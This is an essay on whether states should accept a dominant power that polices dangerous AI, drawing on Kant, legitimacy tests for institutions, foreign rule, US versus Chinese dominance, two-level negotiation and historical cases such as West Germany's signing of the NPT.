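In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred separate states, even though they might go to war at any time, to a "universal monarchy" in which one power had absorbed the others. He observed that every state would like to secure lasting peace by ruling the whole world. But he thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. Kant wanted a federation of free states, in which peace would come from a balance between vigorous competitors.

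Kant's prediction of collapse may not hold for a government with advanced AI, which could supervise distant provinces closely. The despotism might then last, which makes his warning more serious. But Kant was comparing universal monarchy with wars fought with muskets and cannon, and he might have chosen differently if the alternative had been human extinction. A power that policed only dangerous AI and otherwise left states to govern themselves would also be far from a universal monarchy.

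### Tests for an institution

Buchanan and Keohane propose a less demanding standard than Pettit's for bodies that states set up together, such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. They do not require these bodies to be fully just, because people disagree about justice and cannot make progress towards it without institutions that work. They do not require global democracy either, because the conditions for it do not exist. A single state that polices others has less claim to trust than a body those states created jointly, so it should at least meet the same standard.

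| Test | What a dominant power that polices AI would have to do | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability | Avoid persistent violations of basic human rights | It uses AI surveillance against peaceful opponents |
| Comparative benefit | Prevent dangerous AI about as well as any feasible alternative | An international agency could do much better |
| Integrity | Follow its own stated rules and goals | It excuses its own companies or favoured allies |
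| Consent | Keep the continuing agreement of democracies that respect rights | Allies stay only because leaving would cost too much |
| Openness to challenge | Justify its decisions in public and let outsiders contest them | It keeps its evidence secret |

Buchanan and Keohane accept that an institution might fail one or two of the first three tests and still be legitimate if it could correct its faults, the alternative were bad enough and no better institution were available. Supporters of submission could claim this exception for a power that protected humanity from an AI catastrophe. The claim would be less convincing if that power had increased the danger by racing, or had blocked an international agency that might have replaced it.

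Accountability requires standards, information and someone able to impose a penalty, and it must be owed to the right people. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has long been accountable to its biggest donors, which does not ensure that it considers the people its rules affect. A democratic superpower would have a similar fault, because its government would be accountable to its voters, who would not include the foreigners subject to its AI rules. It might also apply its rules unevenly, as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) did in the 1990s, when it was systematically more lenient towards countries with rich and powerful patrons.

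It is hard to be both open and secure, since a full explanation of why an AI model is dangerous might help someone misuse it. But Buchanan and Keohane would presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it. They compare such an institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car. The unexplained American order of June 2026 would be a poor example to follow. One compromise would be to let inspectors from several countries see the secret evidence and publish their conclusions.

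### When people accept foreign rulers

In *Alien Rule* (2013), the sociologist Michael Hechter argued that people can come to see foreign rule as legitimate to the extent that it is effective and fair. Effective rulers provide a growing economy and public services that suit the local culture, and fair rulers apply their procedures impartially.

One of his cases is medieval Genoa, where leading families fought for control of the city. From the 1190s, the Genoese often hired an outsider, called a podestà, to govern them for a year with soldiers and judges he brought with him. He could not marry into a local family or do business in the city, and auditors examined his conduct before he left. Because he belonged to none of the factions, he could keep the peace between them. But the Genoese chose, paid and could replace him, which the subjects of an AI superpower could not do.

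*Resistance to alien rule in Taiwan and Korea* (2009) examines why Koreans resisted Japanese colonial rule more than the Taiwanese did. It argues that resistance requires both a demand for self-determination and people willing to take part. A quiet population may therefore still want independence, so an AI superpower could not take a lack of protest as proof that people accepted its rule.

*Conclusion* (Hechter, 2014), the book's last chapter, says the record of foreign rulers is often "lamentable" because too many of them came to exploit the population. Occupiers who do not plan to stay have little reason to invest in good government. Rulers who exploit people do not gain legitimacy, and they eventually face resistance. An AI superpower might expect to rule permanently, which would give it more reason to invest in good government, but having machines might reduce its need to win people over.

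People may also distrust foreign rulers however they behave. Horne, Ben-Nun Bloom and colleagues (2016), in *The Legitimacy of Alien Rulers*, tested this with American and Israeli students in a laboratory experiment that separated the rulers' foreignness from their other qualities. The students complied less with foreign rulers than with native ones, and the power to punish did not close the gap. Students in a laboratory are a poor substitute for nations, but the result suggests that a dominant power would get more cooperation if each country's own officials enforced the common rules on AI.

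### American and Chinese dominance

People who would live under a dominant power also have reason to care which one it is. Aschenbrenner thinks a dictator with superintelligence would have more concentrated power than anyone in history. He trusts the United States more because its constitution divides power and its citizens can remove their leaders. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), considers the Chinese Communist Party the most worrying candidate because it combines strength in AI with autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. He adds that people in China would be the most likely to suffer. Amodei's company competes with Chinese ones, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

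Supporters of American leadership can also point to the country's record. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to conquer the world. When France left NATO's military command in 1966 and told American troops to leave, they did. China, by contrast, has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, and it requires AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A country that relied on Chinese models might import the resulting censorship.

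People who see a smaller difference usually accept that China is more repressive at home, but they argue that foreigners experience a great power mainly through its foreign policy, and they cite American invasions, coups and sanctions. Gallup's polling has found negative net approval of both countries worldwide. They also doubt that "democracy" would control a superintelligence, because control would fall to whoever was president when it arrived, and that person would have reached office partly through ambition. Since American wealth is already very unequally distributed, they see little reason for foreigners to expect a fair share of what AI produces.

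Some people who fear losing control of AI argue that the Chinese Communist Party might be the safer winner, because a party that wants no rival for power has a strong reason to stop an AI that might become one. They add that Beijing seems willing to accept slower progress for the sake of other goals, citing court rulings that protect Chinese workers from replacement by AI and its reluctance to buy some advanced American chips. But officials in authoritarian states often hide bad news from their superiors, as Soviet officials did after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, and an engineer who warned the public might go to prison.

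Defenders of China's political system reject the comparison between a free country and a tyranny. The political theorist Daniel A. Bell argues in *The China Model* (2015) that a state can choose capable leaders by testing and promoting officials instead of holding national elections. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang proposes a world order based on the ancient Chinese idea of *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", which would treat nobody as an outsider. He distinguishes this from hegemony, in which one country pursues its own interests at the expense of others. William Callahan, a scholar of international relations, replies that *tianxia* could become a new hegemony with China at the centre.

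The evidence clearly favours the United States on rights at home, but much less clearly on accountability to foreigners. In 1986 the United States rejected the International Court of Justice's ruling against its actions in Nicaragua. China rejected an international tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea in 2016, and in 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court. If Pettit is right, either country would dominate other countries once nothing could check it, though the two might use that power very differently.

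The answer also depends on who submits. A democracy would probably have to change fewer of its institutions under American rule than under Chinese rule. American rule might threaten the survival of China's government, and might give Chinese citizens more rights while taking away their national self-government. Today's differences between the United States and China also become a less reliable guide to how each would rule the longer the dominance lasts, because a permanent power would outlast every current leader and perhaps its own constitution.

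### Terms that would make subordination easier to defend

The case for states to obey a dominant power is strongest for a few dangers that no country can handle alone. The power's authority might cover the training of the most dangerous models, the chips needed to train them and the theft of model weights. Even this limited authority could expand, because AI may come to run much of the economy, and authority over AI would then extend to hospitals, courts and schools. To prevent this, an agreement could list the specific dangers under the power's authority and require member states to approve any addition.

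A right to leave would make continued membership better evidence of consent, but a state that left could start racing again. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has this weakness. A member can withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agreement could instead let a state leave the dominant power's supervision only if it accepted equally strict inspection by an international agency. The right to leave would be of little use to a state whose hospitals and industry could not run without the dominant power's models.

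States could also demand a say in decisions, though a small share of the votes may not be enough. At the IMF, the most important decisions need 85 percent of the votes, so the United States, with about a sixth, can block them alone. An AI agreement could require both the dominant power and a majority of the other members to approve each new restriction. In an emergency, the dominant power could act at once, but its order would lapse after, say, 30 days unless the others confirmed it.

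Finally, judges and technical experts from outside the dominant power should be able to examine its evidence, inspect its laboratories and overturn its orders. Kant recognised that a state with no law above it will not readily let foreign courts judge its conduct, and the American and Chinese responses to international rulings support this. Weaker states would therefore need to have this review operating, with some technical or material means of enforcing its rulings, while the dominant power still needed their cooperation.

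## How domestic politics and leaders limit the choice

A government that won good terms for its submission would still have to get them accepted at home. The dominant power would also need domestic support for the promises it made in return.

### The two-level game

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a national leader as negotiating at two tables at once. Foreign leaders sit at one table, and legislators, ministries, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit at the other. The leader can agree abroad only to what enough people at the second table will ratify. Ratification here doesn't require a vote. It fails, for example, if trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme their government has negotiated. Putnam calls the set of agreements a country would ratify its *win-set*, and two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

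Suppose a leading state and a laggard are negotiating over how much of the laggard's AI programme the leading state will supervise. The leading state's legislature will not approve any guarantees unless supervision covers at least, say, 40 percent of the programme.

| Who can block the deal in the weaker state | Most supervision they would all accept | Deals that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| The president alone | 70% | 40% to 70% |
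| The president and voters | 60% | 40% to 60% |
| The president, voters and AI companies | 50% | 40% to 50% |
| The president, voters, AI companies and the army | 30% | None |

Opposition at home can help a negotiator, up to a point. A president who has to satisfy voters can truthfully say that 60 percent is the limit. But once the army can also block the deal, no terms are acceptable to everyone. The leading state might then offer the army something it wants, such as permission to keep its own research centre. If that raised the army's limit to 45 percent, a deal would be possible again.

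Whether people would accept a deal also depends on what they expect to happen without one. Voters who doubt that superintelligence is possible, or who think their country can catch up, see little harm in refusing.

Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a government breaks an agreement because its own country won't ratify it, rather than by choice. In 1919, for example, France dropped its demand to separate the Rhineland from Germany in return for American and British promises to defend France. The US Senate never approved the American promise, and the British one lapsed as a result. A laggard would take the same risk if it closed its AI laboratories before the leading state's legislature approved the agreement.

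A leader can also block a deal that the country would accept. Perhaps 80 percent of the American public and the Senate would have supported the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, which Britain and France could have accepted. President Wilson refused the reservations, and the Senate rejected the treaty.

### What leaders risk by conceding

Some leaders have good reason to fear what will happen to them after they lose power. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans, 2008) found that only about 8 percent of leaders who left office in a regular way, for example after an election, later suffered exile, prison or death. Among those who lost office irregularly, usually in a coup, 80 percent did.

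A leader may therefore care more about how they might lose office than about how likely they are to lose it. Suppose a leader who refuses to submit has a 30 percent chance of regular removal and a 10 percent chance of a coup, and submitting would swap these figures. The total chance of losing office is 40 percent either way, but on Goemans's figures, submitting would raise the leader's risk of exile, prison or death from about 10 percent to about 25 percent.

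Goemans expects coups to be more likely after a defeat, partly because peace terms often restrict the loser's armed forces and so threaten officers' careers. An agreement to close military AI laboratories could raise the risk of a coup in the same way. Chiozza and Goemans (2011) argue that leaders who fear a coup or revolution may have reason to start an international conflict, whereas leaders who expect to leave office peacefully have little to gain from one.

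The type of government also affects whether leaders will concede. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans argues that democratic leaders tend to settle a war they are not winning to satisfy the public, and dictators tend to do so to avoid being overthrown. Mixed regimes, in which several groups compete but much of the population has no access to power, are more likely to keep fighting in the hope that their luck will turn. If China counts as a dictatorship, this theory suggests its leaders could concede. But a government losing an AI race may still believe it is about to catch up, because it has no retreating armies to show that it is losing.

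### The Senate vote of 1958

The United States once banned public spending on studies of its own surrender. In August 1958 the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* reported that the Pentagon was paying for research into when the country should surrender in a nuclear war. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former air force secretary with presidential ambitions, used the story to argue that President Eisenhower had neglected the nation's defences. Eisenhower was reportedly furious when he heard of the research.

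Attention focused on *Strategic Surrender*, a book by Paul Kecskemeti of RAND about how countries had surrendered in the world wars. One closing chapter argued that the threat of nuclear attack alone might, under certain conditions, make a country give in. Kecskemeti also asked Americans to reconsider their dislike of compromise. American Diplomacy's *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* (2004) describes the book as historical analysis and concludes that the government sponsored no surrender study. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *More About Strategic Surrender* (November 1958) reports instead that people had confused the book with another agency's study of survival and surrender. According to the magazine, many wrongly assumed that no such study existed when they found that the book did not deal directly with an American surrender.

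Senator Richard Russell of Georgia amended a spending bill to bar public money for any study of when or how the government should surrender the country to a foreign power. His amendment also cut off the salary of any official who commissioned such a study.

Many senators disliked the amendment but could not find a safe way to oppose it, because voting against it would look like a willingness to surrender. They also worried that passing it would imply that someone in the government had been planning to surrender. John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky called it an expression of distrust in American institutions. He also asked whether it would cover a battlefield surrender like that of Corregidor, the island fortress in the Philippines that fell to Japan in 1942. Lyndon Johnson, the majority leader and a friend of Russell's, spent a night trying to change Russell's mind. Frank Lausche of Ohio wished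 that nobody had proposed the amendment, but thought that withdrawing it would do more harm than good. Time magazine called the affair "the year's silliest issue", but the Senate passed the amendment by 88 votes to 2, and it became law.

The lopsided vote probably overstates how strongly senators felt, since voting no could have ended a career. The vote also came less than three months before an election and ten months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A country used to deferring to a stronger neighbour might have reacted more calmly. Still, the episode shows how hard it can be for a democracy even to study submission, and a government that cannot study the terms it might accept will know little about them if it has to negotiate.

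### West Germany and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, would commit West Germany to more than it had promised its allies in 1954, and the commitment would extend to the Soviet Union. The former chancellor Konrad Adenauer had compared an early version to the Morgenthau Plan, a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister and leader of the Bavarian conservatives, had called it a new Versailles "of cosmic dimensions".

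Many West Germans thought they had no real choice but to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*. The superpowers and nearly every other European state wanted them to. *West Germany's Signature of the NPT* (2018) explains that Moscow would not ratify the treaty until West Germany had signed, and that Washington wanted to ratify together with Moscow, so West Germany's divided government was holding up the whole treaty.

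Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger governed in a coalition of his conservatives and the Social Democrats, whose leader, Willy Brandt, was foreign minister. In July 1968, Brandt warned in *Letter, Minister Willy Brandt to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger* (1968) that the credibility of the government's policy of easing tensions with the East depended on its position on the treaty. Strauss apparently thought Brandt's attitude to the treaty was submissive. According to the National Security Archive, other conservatives feared that signing would leave the country "defenseless" against Moscow. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August must have strengthened that fear, and Kiesinger never approved the treaty.

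Before the September 1969 election, Thomas Hughes of the US State Department reported that domestic politics was beginning to outweigh the foreign pressure to sign. He thought a strong result for the Social Democrats and the small, liberal Free Democrats would make an early signature much more likely, and that an outright conservative majority might strengthen opposition to signing.

The Free Democrats won 5.8 percent of the vote, just above the 5 percent that parties normally needed to enter parliament. If they had fallen short, the conservatives would have had a majority. Instead, the Free Democrats formed a government with Brandt, who became chancellor on 21 October with only two votes more than he needed. West Germany signed the treaty on 28 November.

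When West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the American secretary of state said that the UN Charter gave no country a right to intervene unilaterally by force in West Germany, according to the Wilson Center's *State Department Telegram 199360 to US Embassy Bonn* (1969). He also reaffirmed American security guarantees. West Germany made ratification conditional on talks about how international inspectors would work with Europe's nuclear agency. It did not ratify the treaty until 2 May 1975, according to IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020).

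West Germany's military position hardly changed between September and November 1969, so the change of government is the most likely reason it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it did. Kiesinger's resistance may also have helped Brandt get the assurances he received, as Putnam's theory would predict. But West Germany was giving up weapons it had never built, and its companies could still sell nuclear reactors. Any government would find it much harder to survive closing a working AI industry.

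### What voters say about subordination

Donald Trump began saying in late 2024 that Canada should become the 51st American state. In January 2025, the Angus Reid Institute found that 90 percent of Canadians would vote against joining, and 80 percent told Ipsos they would never vote for it. But when Ipsos specified that Canadians would get full American citizenship and have their savings converted into US dollars, 43 percent of those aged 18 to 34 said they would vote to join. Trump also wanted control of Greenland, where 85 percent opposed joining the United States in a poll published that January.

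Trump's pressure also changed Canadian politics. The governing Liberals trailed by more than 20 points at the start of 2025 but won the April election under a new leader, Mark Carney, who campaigned on resisting that pressure. Putnam anticipated this kind of backlash and thought it more likely when the public sees the country applying the pressure as an adversary. A dominant power that openly demanded submission might therefore narrow the terms a weaker state's voters would accept.

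These polls asked about giving up statehood, the most extreme form of submission. Public opinion constrains milder forms less. In a 2022 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 71 percent of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons, yet the government has kept its promise not to build them. Foreign inspection of a few AI laboratories might attract much less attention than annexation or nuclear weapons, at least until people lost jobs or a service they used because of it.

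### Nationalism and the party in China

The Chinese Communist Party would undermine one of its main claims to rule if it let the United States supervise Chinese AI laboratories. The party claims credit for ending the "century of humiliation", which Chinese schoolchildren learn about as a time when foreign powers forced unequal treaties on a weak China. In 1915 President Yuan Shikai gave in to an ultimatum from Japan and accepted most of its Twenty-One Demands, and patriots afterwards marked the date as National Humiliation Day. Four years later, the peacemakers at Versailles gave Germany's former rights in Shandong province to Japan. Students protested in Beijing, and China's delegates refused to sign the treaty. The party traces its origins partly to those protests.

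The party has more control over public debate than an elected government. Putnam notes that such independence makes it easier to reach an agreement but harder to use domestic opposition as an excuse. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues that Chinese leaders overcome this problem by choosing when to allow nationalist protests. In 1999, they allowed protests after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the protests made it harder for them to compromise. In 2001, they prevented protests after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, which left them more room to settle.

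The way a government explains a concession also affects how strongly the public objects. In a survey experiment on a dispute over islands, the political scientists Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found that Chinese respondents objected less to backing down if their government justified it in certain ways, such as by accepting UN mediation. Beijing might likewise be able to defend at home a rule from an international agency that it could not defend if it came from Washington.

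What China would have to give up matters as much as who asked for it. The country's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The plan is mostly about using AI throughout the economy, partly to cope with an ageing population. A promise not to build superintelligence would therefore do the party little harm if Chinese factories and hospitals could keep their AI, but a promise that slowed economic growth would threaten the party's other main claim to rule, that it has made people richer.

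American talk of victory makes it harder for China to promise even something less demanding than submission. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". At a conference in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant said this made it very difficult for people in China to argue for safety measures.

### Who benefits from the race in Washington

Some American companies and politicians would lose a useful argument if the race ended. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, which traces how companies have used the idea:

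- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could put American companies behind Chinese ones.
- The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI called for more military spending on AI to counter China, and won large Pentagon contracts.
- Opponents of a Californian bill on safety testing said in 2024 that it would let China take the lead.
- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the 2025 AI Action Plan.
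- Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essay on the race, and it reportedly grew to more than $1.5 billion.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this belief survives because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it did not become law. Supporters had warned that without the ban the United States would lose to China.

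An argument can be correct even if it serves its supporters' interests, and Transformer accepts that some supporters sincerely believe this one. Critics of the race have backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also financed two research organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's policy of restricting China's access to chips.

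If China visibly stood down, American AI companies could no longer cite Chinese competition as a reason to avoid regulation, and Congress might find it easier to limit American AI. But companies that still opposed limits would have a strong reason to accuse China of cheating, and because AI research is hard to monitor, China might not be able to disprove the charge.

American companies are also divided over chip exports. Nvidia wants to sell chips abroad and has called export controls misguided, while Anthropic wants stricter ones. Putnam shows that such divisions can help foreign negotiators, who may find allies in the other country. For example, Nvidia might lobby for a deal that let a laggard buy American chips in exchange for accepting inspections.

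### American promises in the autumn of 2026

President Trump's position on AI shifted repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he signed an accord with AI companies containing voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. The Washington Examiner reported a few days later that he was setting up a government task force on AI. In early November he told Reuters that he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

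A foreign government could not tell from these statements what limits Trump would accept on American AI. They do not flatly contradict one another, since a president can oppose regulation and still welcome voluntary standards. His comment about guardrails suggests a Chinese withdrawal might make him more willing to accept some, but his later remark suggests he might still refuse any strict enough to matter.

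The Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November. According to Reuters, investors worried that the result might slow the construction of data centres. Reason magazine reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wanted the next Congress to prioritise a ban on AI that builds better AI. Such a ban would help reassure a state that was considering standing down, but Trump could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him.

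A new president can also undo much of what the last one promised. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in 2025. In 2018 he had left the nuclear agreement with Iran, which Barack Obama had made in 2015 without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. A treaty is harder to get because it needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Even then, a president may still be able to end it alone, as Jimmy Carter did with the defence treaty with Taiwan. Every few years, elections therefore revive the type-shift problem, which is the danger that a government's aims will change.

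Other countries at least get some warning of a change in American policy, because they can read what election candidates say and watch Congress debate. China's leaders settle their disagreements in private, so a state that relied on a Chinese promise might learn of a change only after it had happened.

### Submission without an open decision

A crisis could persuade a country to accept terms it would normally reject. In June 1940, with the German army deep inside France, the French government turned to Philippe Pétain, a hero of the First World War. He asked for an armistice, and on 10 July parliament voted 569 to 80 to give him full powers. Germany at first left part of France unoccupied because it did not want the French navy and empire to join the British side, but it occupied the rest in November 1942. After the war a French court condemned Pétain to death for treason, but Charles de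 Gaulle reduced the sentence to life imprisonment.

The French gave in in 1940 because most of their leaders thought the war was lost. A crisis may have the opposite effect if people believe they can still catch up. After Sputnik, Americans spent more on missiles, space and science, and the Senate voted against even studying surrender. News that a rival was close to superintelligence might likewise make a country race harder. By the time everyone agreed that the race was lost, the leading state might no longer need to offer good terms. A serious AI accident could make people more cautious, but they would fear the technology itself, so they might prefer a joint halt to putting one state in charge of it.

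A leader with a reputation for toughness might find it easier to persuade the public that a concession was necessary. Americans often cite Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist who visited Beijing in 1972. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) agrees that American presidents with a conciliatory reputation are less credible when they propose arms reductions, but argues that they can make up for this by winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators and giving them something in return. Hawks are also less likely to want a concession. Willy Brandt, for example, signed a treaty that his more hawkish predecessor as West German chancellor would not.

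A state could also submit gradually, without a vote, as its hospitals, banks and army came to rely on foreign AI. Governments have hidden larger concessions than this. In 1957 Denmark's prime minister, H. C. Hansen, secretly let the United States know by letter that he would not object to nuclear weapons in Greenland, although Danish policy ruled them out on Danish soil. The public did not learn of the letter until 1995.

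Gradual dependence is probably the most likely route for a middle power, because it gives opponents no single decision to fight. But a government that never admits it is giving up independence cannot openly demand guarantees in return. The country could end up as dependent as one that had formally submitted, without the inspectors, chips or voting rights it might have won in a formal agreement.

China is much less likely to drift into dependence on the United States, since it has spent years trying to reduce its need for American chips. Its leaders could instead decide not to fund a race to superintelligence, without announcing it. That would avoid a public humiliation, but American leaders would have little reason to slow down unless inspectors could confirm the decision. Chinese nationalists would find inspections the hardest part to accept.
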